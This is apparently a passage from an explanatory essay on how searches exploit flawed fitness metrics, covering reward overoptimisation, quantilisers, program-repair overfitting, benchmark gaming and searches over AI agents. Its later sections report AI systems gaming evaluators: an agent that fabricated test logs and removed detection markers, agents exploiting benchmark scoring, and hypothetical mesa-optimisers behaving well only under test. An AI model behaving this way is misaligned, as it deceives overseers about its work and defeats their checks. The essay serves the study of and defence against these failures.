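where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and vanishes at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's divergence. If the best number of answers were 32, for example, choosing from 60,000 would be no better than not choosing at all. Gao and colleagues settled on the curve with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also raised the gold scores.

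If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the gold score would rise steadily with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal form. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get very long. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and value are dependent, because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They add that Gao's models may simply have had heavier tails.

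The main gap in the 2022 study was that it found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With M comparisons, this score closely followed a + b√(ln M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.

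The evidence is stronger for slow growth than for a square-root form. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%. When the comparisons contained random mistakes, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted significantly better when the comparisons had no such mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain cannot exceed

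σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that K should grow in step with ln M. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, this means that twice as many comparisons justify choosing from about twice as many answers. The theorem supports the early part of Gao's curve, in which the gain rises with √K, but it sets a ceiling and does not predict a fall. In the proof that a search can come close to the ceiling, the proxy makes ideal use of the comparisons, and the gain from such a proxy would level off.

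### Stopping early

All these results suggest limiting the search. In the rare-exploit model, the best limit is about 900 candidates, but only if one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit. If the true rate is one in 1,000, stopping at 900 gives an expected value of 1.3, while stopping at about 130 gives 2.3.

A team cannot tell from the scores in advance how common exploits are. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would have to examine about 30,000 random candidates and find no exploit, which is far more work than the search itself. Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold scores. A team without a gold model would need human judgements or some other measure of true value to do the same.

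### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that makes money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as programs that competent engineers would write, and picks at random from the fraction q with the highest scores instead of taking the best candidate.

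This bounds the expected harm. If a candidate has probability p(x) in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser picks it with probability p(x)/q or not at all. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost of the quantiliser's choice ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a random candidate.

Suppose each exploit in the earlier model does £10,000 of damage. A random candidate then costs £1 on average. A random choice from the top 1%, where 1% of candidates are exploits, costs £100 on average, which is exactly the bound. The best candidate from a very large search costs nearly £10,000 on average.

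Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. Each candidate has only n chances to enter the search, so the expected cost is at most n times that of a random candidate. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as choosing at random from the top 1%. The quantiliser does slightly better in the model, with an expected true value of 2.64 compared with 2.48, and generating more candidates does not make its choice worse.

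Quantilising still needs a good value of q. Choosing from the top 0.1% raises the expected value to 3.06, but the top 0.01% contains only exploits. The bound is also useful only if a random candidate is known to be safe, and rare disasters are as hard to rule out by sampling as rare exploits. The bound no longer holds when the search breeds candidates repeatedly. If a search quantilises at 1%, makes edited copies of the survivors and quantilises again, an exploit that the edits leave intact can become 10,000 times as common as it was at the start.

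### Penalties for leaving a trusted distribution

A third way to limit pressure is to maximise the average score minus β times the divergence from a trusted distribution. Developers often use such a penalty when training chatbots by reinforcement learning. In Gao et al.'s experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

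Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if errors have heavy tails. Suppose one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, with a divergence of only 0.15. If one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 times also adds about 10, with a divergence of 0.0003. In both cases, the chatbot's other answers need not improve. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50.

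The researchers tested two public reward models for heavy tails and found no clear sign of them. In one model, they searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using that text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tests measured the tail of the score, not of the error.

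Capping the score removes the heavy tail. With scores in the rare-exploit model capped at 3, a search of 100,000 candidates ends in a tie between about 135 honest candidates and ten exploits. A random choice among them is worth 3.06 on average, whereas the uncapped winner is worth almost nothing. But a cap also discards real differences above it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a cap that made a huge loss count the same as a moderate one would remove a stock-trading program's incentive to avoid the huge loss. Setting the cap requires outside knowledge of which scores are credible, such as the geometry that ruled out circle packings above 2.88.

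A team that can reliably recognise exploits may not need to limit the search. In the model, the ten or so exploits among 100,000 candidates have the highest scores. Inspecting about 11 candidates, from the highest score down, would find the best honest one, worth 4.38 on average, compared with 2.93 from stopping the search at the ideal moment. A real search may need more inspections because exploits multiply, as they did in the transaction searches.

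## How can one show that a fitness metric measures what is wanted?

Stopping early and capping the score limit the damage a bad metric can do, but they don't improve the metric. A team would rather find out beforehand whether its metric is good enough to guide a search. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they need evidence that test scores reflect the trait. *Validity* is their term for the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of something for a stated use.

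### What psychologists count as evidence

*Content* evidence shows that the items in a test fairly sample everything the tester cares about. A driving test that covers only parking has little content evidence, however accurately the examiner marks it.

*Criterion* evidence compares the scores with an outcome that matters in itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but does care about something the block test predicts.

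*Construct* evidence is necessary when no set of items and no single outcome fully defines the quality being measured. The tester then has to work out what else should be true if the test measured that quality, and check it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlate with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Academic ambition could also explain this, but it is unlikely to, because the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

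The delivery company searching for a route planner could use all three. It could check that the simulated parcels include village addresses, compare simulated delivery times with real ones, and see whether planners with better scores also lead to fewer complaints.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats these as parts of one inquiry into what a score means, and names two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the quality, as the KV-cache metric left out memory, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. For example, a reading test is too easy for a pupil who already knows the passage, and a science test with difficult wording is too hard for a pupil who knows the science but reads badly. In a search, irrelevant easiness produces exploits, and irrelevant difficulty makes good candidates lose. The second problem is harder to notice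 because nobody examines the losing candidates.

Correlations can give a rough minimum for such contamination. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity has nothing to do with arithmetic, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. A team could do the same calculation for a reward model's scores and answer length, if it assumes that length is irrelevant to quality.

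### Why the evidence has to match the use

Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Messick adds that scores depend on both the questions and the people answering them, so a test that works for one group may fail for another.

Engineers often check a metric on designs that people made or on a random sample of candidates, then use it to pick one winner from thousands that a program has adapted to the metric, so the search changes both the use and the group. The nearest equivalent in psychology is coaching. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's point that a test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' performance in school along with their scores, but a poor one if coaching raises only the scores. By the same reasoning, a team should check whether its metric and its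 goal improve together during the search, because a correlation measured beforehand does not show that they will.

The following ten candidates show how much a correlation can hide.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.94 over all ten candidates, which most engineers would consider excellent, but exactly zero among the top four. The metric reliably separates bad candidates from good ones but does not distinguish among the good ones, where most of a search takes place. The damage here is small, because J is nearly as good as H. But if the search went on to produce a candidate with a score of 14, the table would give no indication of its quality.

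Some loss of correlation at the top is ordinary arithmetic and needs no fault in the metric. If score and quality are normally distributed with correlation r, and selection leaves a fraction k of the original variance in the scores, the correlation among the selected candidates is

r√k / √(1 − r² + r²k).

For the top 1% of scores, k is about 0.097, so a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.54 and one of 0.7 to 0.29. Higher scores still mean higher quality on average, but less reliably. If the top scorers include exploits, however, the correlation among them can be negative.

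A random sample does little to reveal either problem, because the few candidates that matter most to the search have almost no effect on the correlation the engineer calculates.

### Program repair, where someone checked

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from automated program repair. GenProg and similar systems search for a patch (an edit to a faulty program) that makes every test pass, including at least one that fails because of the fault. *ComPass* (2026) gives the field's usual terms. A patch that passes the tests is *plausible*. A plausible patch is *correct* if it behaves like the fix the developer intended, and *overfitting* if it does not.

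By 2014, GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. A similar system, AE, had patches for 54 of the same 105. The developers of a third, RSRepair, tried it on 24 of GenProg's 55 defects, and it produced patches for all 24. Several papers had analysed these patches, but none had systematically checked whether they were correct.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked automatically generated patches in two steps. They reran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they read each plausible patch, meaning one that produced the correct outputs, in context to see whether it removed the defect. They also built Kali, a deliberately crude patch generation system that can only remove functionality.

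| System | Defects tried | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

The fall from 55 to 2 had two causes. First, 304 of GenProg's 414 patches did not produce the right output for the tests they had supposedly passed, largely because many test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error. This was a fault in the evaluator. Second, only five of the 110 patches that did pass were correct. The evaluator worked correctly on these 110, but the metric was wrong, because passing those tests was weak evidence of a correct program.

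Judging whether a patch is correct takes some discretion, so the result could have been a matter of opinion. To guard against this, Qi and colleagues found or wrote a test that exposed the error in each incorrect patch. The developer's own version of the program passed all the new tests they wrote. They also say that the right behaviour was clear for all of these defects, which would not be true of every bug.

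### Deleting the feature that fails

Qi and colleagues read the patches and found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27.

Deletion scores well because often the only test that uses a feature is the one that reveals its fault, so a program without the feature passes every test. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty check for oversized numbers in an image library, which reopened a security hole that had let remote attackers run their own code. As with GenProg's empty sorted list, the tests were adequate for checking people's work but not for guiding a search.

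Kali tests this explanation. It ranks up to 500 statements by how likely they are to be involved in the defect, then tries forcing each branch one way, inserting an early return, and removing the statement. Although it cannot write new program logic, it did at least as well as the other three systems. Each system produced only two or three correct patches, too few to show which was best. But the comparison does show that GenProg's more elaborate search had produced no visible benefit on these defects. The developers could have run such a control before publishing any results.

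Kali's three correct patches show that deletion is sometimes right, so a rule against deletions would have been a mistake. Qi and colleagues also found that the incorrect patches often pinpoint the lines that need to change, so a developer can use them as clues. Passing the tests is therefore fairly good evidence that a patch is near the fault, but poor evidence that it fixes the fault.

An earlier study with human developers had not revealed any of this. Researchers asked developers to do maintenance tasks on patched code and found GenProg's patches at least as easy to maintain as human ones. They did not ask whether the patches were correct, and code with a feature removed may well be easier to maintain.

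### Better tests did not produce better patches

One remedy is to improve the tests and search again. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced one. GenProg returned 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it returned no patches.

An empty result is better than a false repair, but it means that the metric was only part of the problem. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. The search also had little to guide it. Most of the defects had one failing test, so a candidate halfway to a repair scored no higher than the original program.

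*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reached a similar result with automatically generated tests on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests changed which patches the system produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. A generator can supply new inputs, but somebody still has to know the correct outputs.

### Replies and later evidence

GenProg's developers accepted part of the criticism. UMass's web page for the *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, which covers a successor to the set of 105 defects, includes thanks to Qi and colleagues and says that some of the test suites are too weak to support strong claims about correctness. It explains that the benchmark uses tests written by each project's programmers because its creators did not know enough to reconstruct what those programmers intended. It also describes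 the stricter checks as based on the critics' "intuitions and insights" about what the programs should do. Every check on a metric does involve another judgement, but that objection carries less weight here because a crude deletion often removed something users plainly needed. GenProg's website, maintained by squaresLab, now calls the original 105-defect benchmark deprecated and discourages its use.

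Martin Rinard, one of the critics, complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM about a December 2019 article on program repair that the developers' websites still did not reflect the corrected results. He also repeated that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the programs did, which leaves 69 real ones.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) provides independent evidence, though Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, also worked on this study. The researchers used 998 faulty versions of six small programs, which students had written for a course. Each program had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and software generated most of the other by analysing a model solution. A repair system searched for patches using one set, and the researchers judged those patches with the other. The patches were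 unlikely to raise the share of tests not used in the search that a program passed. When a program already passed most tests, the systems were as likely to break a test as to fix one.

Test suites led to better patches when they covered more of the program, and when a person wrote them. Students, who were graded on how many of the instructor's tests they passed, also overfitted, and the repair systems did no worse than the students. So a beginner trying to satisfy an automatic marker may, like a repair system, write code that passes the tests without being correct.

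The size of the problem varies with the system and the bugs. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) gives a rate of 92–98% for the three systems that Qi and colleagues studied, but those figures match the share of all attempted defects without a correct patch, including defects with no patch at all. Of the plausible patches, 89–95% were incorrect. A 2018 study on other benchmarks found 73–81%.

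Systems that use information besides the tests have done better. Prophet learns from a large collection of human fixes what correct patches tend to look like. According to Rinard's letter, it produced correct patches for 18 of the 69 real bugs and incorrect patches that passed the tests for another 21, so a developer who accepted every patch would still have been wrong more often than right.

*ComPass* (2026) still describes overfitting as a significant challenge. Researchers have built many tools to detect overfitting patches automatically, but *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) concludes that current ones offer limited practical benefit. It recommends comparing every detector with random selection. If 18 of 39 plausible patches are correct, a randomly chosen patch will be correct 46% of the time, and a detector has to beat that rate by enough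 to justify the effort of using it.

### Cheap substitutes for full training

Some metrics are deliberately imperfect because the real measurement would take too long. Neural architecture search looks for a good layout of a neural network, and training every candidate properly could take years of computing. A popular shortcut is to train one large network that contains all the candidates as parts. The search then scores each candidate with the weights inherited from the large network, without further training.

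For this purpose only the ranking matters, and researchers usually measure it with Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs,

if there are no ties. A τ of 0.6 means that the shortcut ranks 80% of pairs correctly. In the table of ten candidates τ is 0.87 overall and zero among the top four, so this measure can hide the same weakness.

Shared weights can rank candidates badly because they are a compromise among thousands of layouts. A layout that happens to work well with them has an advantage over one that would be excellent with weights of its own. Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues tested the method in 2019 by training candidates separately and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from shared weights. They concluded that sharing weights distorted the ranking so much that it no longer reflected the candidates' true performance.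 They also found that leading search methods did about as well on average as choosing layouts at random, a control much like Kali.

A weak substitute for true quality may still be good enough to choose a shortlist. Suppose it correlates 0.7 with true quality across 1,000 candidates, and both are normally distributed. The candidate it ranks highest should be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average. If the team fully trains the top 20 and keeps the best of those, the expected advantage rises to about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with about 3.2 from fully training all 1,000. The team gets nearly all of the benefit with 2% of the training, as long as the correlation holds among the top candidates.

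Google researchers used a longer series of such steps to find Lion, which they published in 2023. Lion is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. The search evolved short programs for this rule, starting from a standard one called AdamW, and scored each program by how well a small network trained with it. The researchers wanted a rule that worked for large networks, but training one for every candidate would have taken far too much computing power.

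While the search ran, the researchers also tested its best programs on larger tasks that did not affect the score. In some runs the score on the small tasks kept rising after performance on the larger ones had begun to fall. They therefore passed the best programs through a sequence of tests, first on tasks about ten times as large and then about a hundred times as large, and dropped any that failed to beat AdamW. The rule they ended up with is simple. If g is the current gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and m is a running average of past gradients, Lion moves each weight by a fixed step whose direction depends only on the sign of

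βm + (1 − β)g,

apart from a separate term that keeps the weights small. It trained several kinds of large model better or more cheaply than AdamW did.

Each larger task tests the rules under conditions closer to their real use, and only the few that survive go through the tests that need the most computation. The procedure misses any rule that works badly on small networks but well on large ones, because the first stage discards it. The evidence for the surviving rules is also limited. The researchers warned that Lion was probably no better than AdamW when each training step used fewer than 64 examples.

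### Benchmarks that have become targets

A language model benchmark becomes a fitness metric when a developer uses it to choose between models, prompts or agents. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how well benchmarks support the claims people make with them. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misdirected research. It also offers a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

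*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two ideas from psychology, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks. Measures of the same ability should agree with each other and agree less with measures of other abilities. If two reasoning benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a test of general knowledge, they may not be measuring reasoning.

Audits of single benchmarks have found plainer faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, with tests that check whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.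 The share of problems with faulty tests is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed.

The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a flawed test that rejects a different but equally good fix. Most of the easier problems no longer separate the top-ranked models, so a few extra points may reflect memorization more than skill.

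In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight benchmarks for AI agents with an agent that solved none of the tasks. It scored 100% on six of them by exploiting the way they were scored. A perfect score on those six benchmarks is therefore possible without any ability to do the tasks, so a developer who searches for the highest score needs some other reason to believe the result. The test does not show that any published result came about in this way.

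### A procedure for checking a metric

One can run controls before the search by scoring a candidate that does nothing, one that returns an empty answer and one that deletes whatever fails. This takes a few evaluations. In a repair problem with 100 tests and one failure, the untouched program already scores 99%, so a score of 100% is an improvement of only one test. If a control scores close to the best candidates, either the metric is missing something or the task is easy, and someone has to check which. Published exploits are also worth trying.

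A team can check a fitness metric by measuring the goal in a second way that is unlikely to share the metric's faults, as with the two sets of tests that Smith and colleagues used. The team needs to apply the second measure to both the top-ranked candidates and a random sample. The top candidates should come from different lineages, since close relatives often share an exploit. With 20 unrelated candidates, the correlation between the two measures has a standard error of about 1/√19, or 0.23, so a value of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 candidates, the standard error is 0.1. If the team can't measure that many, it can at least check whether the top group scores higher than the random group on the second measure.

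**Experts can inspect the leading candidates.** They must judge each one against the goal itself, not against something else, such as the maintenance tasks that made GenProg's patches look good. Including a few candidates with known faults, without telling the experts which ones, shows how often they miss one. Inspection is slow, and when the experts disagree with the metric, the metric is not necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt by touch, then came to trust them over touch because thermometers proved much more consistent. A metric can likewise come to be trusted over expert judgment, but only if it predicts many other things correctly.

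**A metric needs to be validated again after every search and every repair.** A new or larger search reaches candidates that the earlier evidence did not cover. Changing the metric creates a new one, which Cronbach and Meehl say needs fresh data. GenProg produced 13 incorrect patches after its tests had been corrected, which is a good reason to follow that advice. Each validation takes more work, so a team that changes its metric every week will probably have to settle for the controls and a few inspections in most weeks.

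A metric that fails these checks may still be useful. Cronbach and Meehl would allow an unproven test to suggest possibilities that other evidence must then confirm, and a team can likewise use a weak metric to draw up a shortlist.

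## What changes when the search produces AI systems or training recipes?

Most of the winners described so far were finished objects, such as a circuit, a patch or a set of circles. Researchers now also run searches whose winners are AI systems or recipes for training them. The loop of proposing, scoring and selecting is the same, but two things differ.

One change is that the proposer may be able to reason about the evaluator. The GenProg program that deleted its target files did so by accident. An AI agent can read a description of the scoring, work out which shortcut would raise its score, and try it deliberately. It can also describe its program in a way that hides the shortcut from a reviewer. Dharna and colleagues argue from 26 anecdotes that large pretrained models have not solved the older problems of search and can make them worse.

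A winning AI system also keeps acting after the search ends, mostly in situations nobody tested. A checker can confirm everything that matters about a cap set, but a benchmark of 200 questions samples very few of the millions of requests a chatbot may answer. The developer has to infer how the chatbot will handle the rest, and that inference fails if it behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

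### How selection can produce different behaviour under test

Such a difference can arise without any intention to deceive, as it did with the self-copying programs that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs. Those programs came from research on evolution at high mutation rates, which Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and colleagues published in 2001. The programs were short lists of instructions, with no model of a test or of anyone running one.

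Mutants that stop copying during the test can spread even if they are very rare. Suppose 10,000 mutants copy themselves 10% faster than their ancestors, and one of them stops copying when it receives the test inputs. The test deletes the other 9,999. The survivor joins 10,000 ordinary programs, and because its line grows 10% faster per generation, its descendants make up half the population after about 97 generations.

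A search can favour candidates that behave differently in tests when the tests penalise something, such as fast copying, that the normal environment rewards. Many searches over AI systems score candidates only in tests, so nothing rewards a candidate for misbehaving elsewhere. The problem can still arise if one test rewards what another penalises and candidates can tell the two apart. For example, a search might reward a coding agent for finishing quickly and penalise it for skipping security checks, but look for skipped checks only in tasks with a recognisable layout. An agent that skipped the checks in all other tasks would then score higher than one that always ran them.

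### A system with a goal of its own

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe how a search may find a system that itself performs a search, comparing possible actions by how well they serve some objective. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one the original search selected for. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want many other things and often choose to have no children.

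Hubinger's team also explain how such a system might pass a test to protect its objective. It would need to have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect this threat to end eventually. It would then behave well as long as the threat lasted.

This would resemble the behaviour of Ofria's programs, which also passed the test and acted differently elsewhere. But his programs had a fixed response to particular inputs, so changing the inputs removed that response. A system protecting a goal could respond to any sign of a test, including kinds of test it had never encountered.

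The two explanations need different evidence. To detect a learned response to a test, a researcher can change one feature of the test at a time and see when the behaviour changes. To detect a goal, the researcher can move what the system seems to be pursuing, or block its usual route there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did something like this in 2022 with agents trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned to pursue the wrong target competently, but this does not show that they compared plans, let alone that they knew about a test. Showing that would take evidence of how a system chooses its actions, such as measurements of its internal workings.

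### Searches over an agent's code

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called a harness, that gives it instructions and tools and controls what happens at each step. The harness is ordinary code, so a search can edit it.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. The system keeps an archive of versions, picks one, has it modify itself and scores the result on programming tasks. Its success rate on tasks from SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

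The researchers also tried to use this process to correct a fault. The agent sometimes claimed to have run a test, and produced a convincing log of the results, without using any tool. The evaluator detected these false reports using markers in the log that showed where the agent had really used a tool. One new version removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The evaluator could then no longer detect false reports, so the version scored well without being more truthful.

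The evaluator relied on a log that the candidate's own code produced, much as the Cloudcast simulator took its prices from the submitted plan. The instruction had no means of enforcement, but a separate process that ran the tools and kept its own log would have put the log out of the candidate's control. A language model wrote this edit, so it may have been deliberate, but an accidental deletion would have received the same score.

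*Harmony Harness*, whose search reached a false 100 on 30 security tasks, scores each harness on two goals. The code that the agent writes must pass its functional tests, and it must withstand a known attack that the agent cannot see while it works. What users want is code that does both. If F is the share of tasks with working code and S is the share with secure code, the share with both lies between

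max(0, F + S − 1) and min(F, S).

If 70% of tasks get working code (F) and 60% get secure code (S), the share that get code that is both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The search therefore raises both F and S, and at the end it compares harnesses by the lower of their two scores and picks the one with the highest. This prevents a harness from being picked for secure code that does not work.

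Using two goals gives less protection if one of the evaluators is faulty. If S is wrongly measured as 100%, both limits equal F, so the harness appears to succeed on both goals whenever its code works. In the example, the selection score rises from 60% to 70% although the code is no more secure.

As in the KV-cache search, the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect. Across pairs of harnesses, differences in code were almost uncorrelated with differences in the two scores.

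### Searches over training recipes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) turned the competition into a task for LLM-guided program search. The LLM doing the search can edit any part of the training program, so it could easily cheat by choosing easier validation text or rewriting the loss function to return a small number.

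The environment therefore inserts the critical parts when the program runs and overrides any changes to them. It fixes the training data, the validation data, the validation sequence length, the loss function, and the masks that stop the model from seeing the text it has to predict. This is stronger than the comments that marked the editable code in the KV-cache search, because changing a protected part has no effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the loss function also prevents the search from discovering a better one. The environment could be less restrictive by letting the program choose its own training loss and inserting the standard loss only for validation.

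The fastest of about 900 programs took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the record at the time. Its main change, which an expert can read and understand, was to store the largest weight matrices at lower precision. During the search, the database ranked programs by average time per step multiplied by validation loss. By that measure, a program with 10% less time per step and a 10% higher loss would rank better, although a loss of 3.61 would be useless here. The separate requirement to reach a loss of 3.28 kept such programs from winning.

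In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three public recipes to improve. No human chose proposals or repaired failed trials during the search.

| Recipe | Score | Trials | Start | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte of text (lower is better) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Combined score on language tasks (higher is better) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
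| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds to train an image classifier (lower is better) | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 |

Code outside the recipe calculated every score. For the image classifier, a separate script did the timing, so a recipe could not report a false time. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 beat the best result so far and 592 ran properly without beating it. The other 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

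The researchers also timed the original image recipe on their own equipment before the search. It took 26.36 seconds, compared with the published time of 27.30. If they had compared their winner with the published time, the improvement would have been 7.9% instead of 4.6%, and much of it would have come from the change in how they measured.

The large gain on NanoChat is a real improvement, but its size depends on the hardware and on the fixed time limit for training. One agent found a faster way to compute attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Someone limited by the amount of text instead would gain much less. On Parameter Golf, the gain was 0.81% after 900 trials. How much of that is luck depends on how much results vary between repeated runs of the same recipe.

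Agents learned from records of earlier trials, including failed ones. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, agents with access to those records lowered the score by 0.73%, compared with 0.33% for agents without them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses small classifiers called probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt, which takes far less computation than having a second language model read the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for better probe designs, starting from an existing one. The fitness metric combined the rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

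The study's validation data contained only short prompts. Its test data also included long prompts, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). One of the designs that AlphaEvolve found beat the standard probes on the test data, and resampling the data gave a probability above 95% that it was better. This is good evidence that the search did more than fit its validation set. But the team's methods did little to stop attackers who kept changing their prompts in response to the probe, because a fixed set of prompts does not include the new ones these attackers write.

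Kramár and colleagues also trained probes from many random starting points and kept those that did best on the validation data. These probes did better on the test data too. The company can deploy the best probe, but its score does not show how well that design usually works, as with the best of 40 runs on the Heilbronn problem.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most extensive test of such a search. The project was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The search was for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, one kind at a time.

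For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

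The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps, the ordinary average is about 60%, but the geometric mean is about 20%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

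The table shows the best result for each failure and the kind of material in another benchmark that did not count toward the score.

| Failure | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a faulty reward | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
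| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, from the same benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Questions with a false premise |

On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The privacy and power-seeking tests are weaker evidence of a general change than the others because they came from benchmarks the search was already using.

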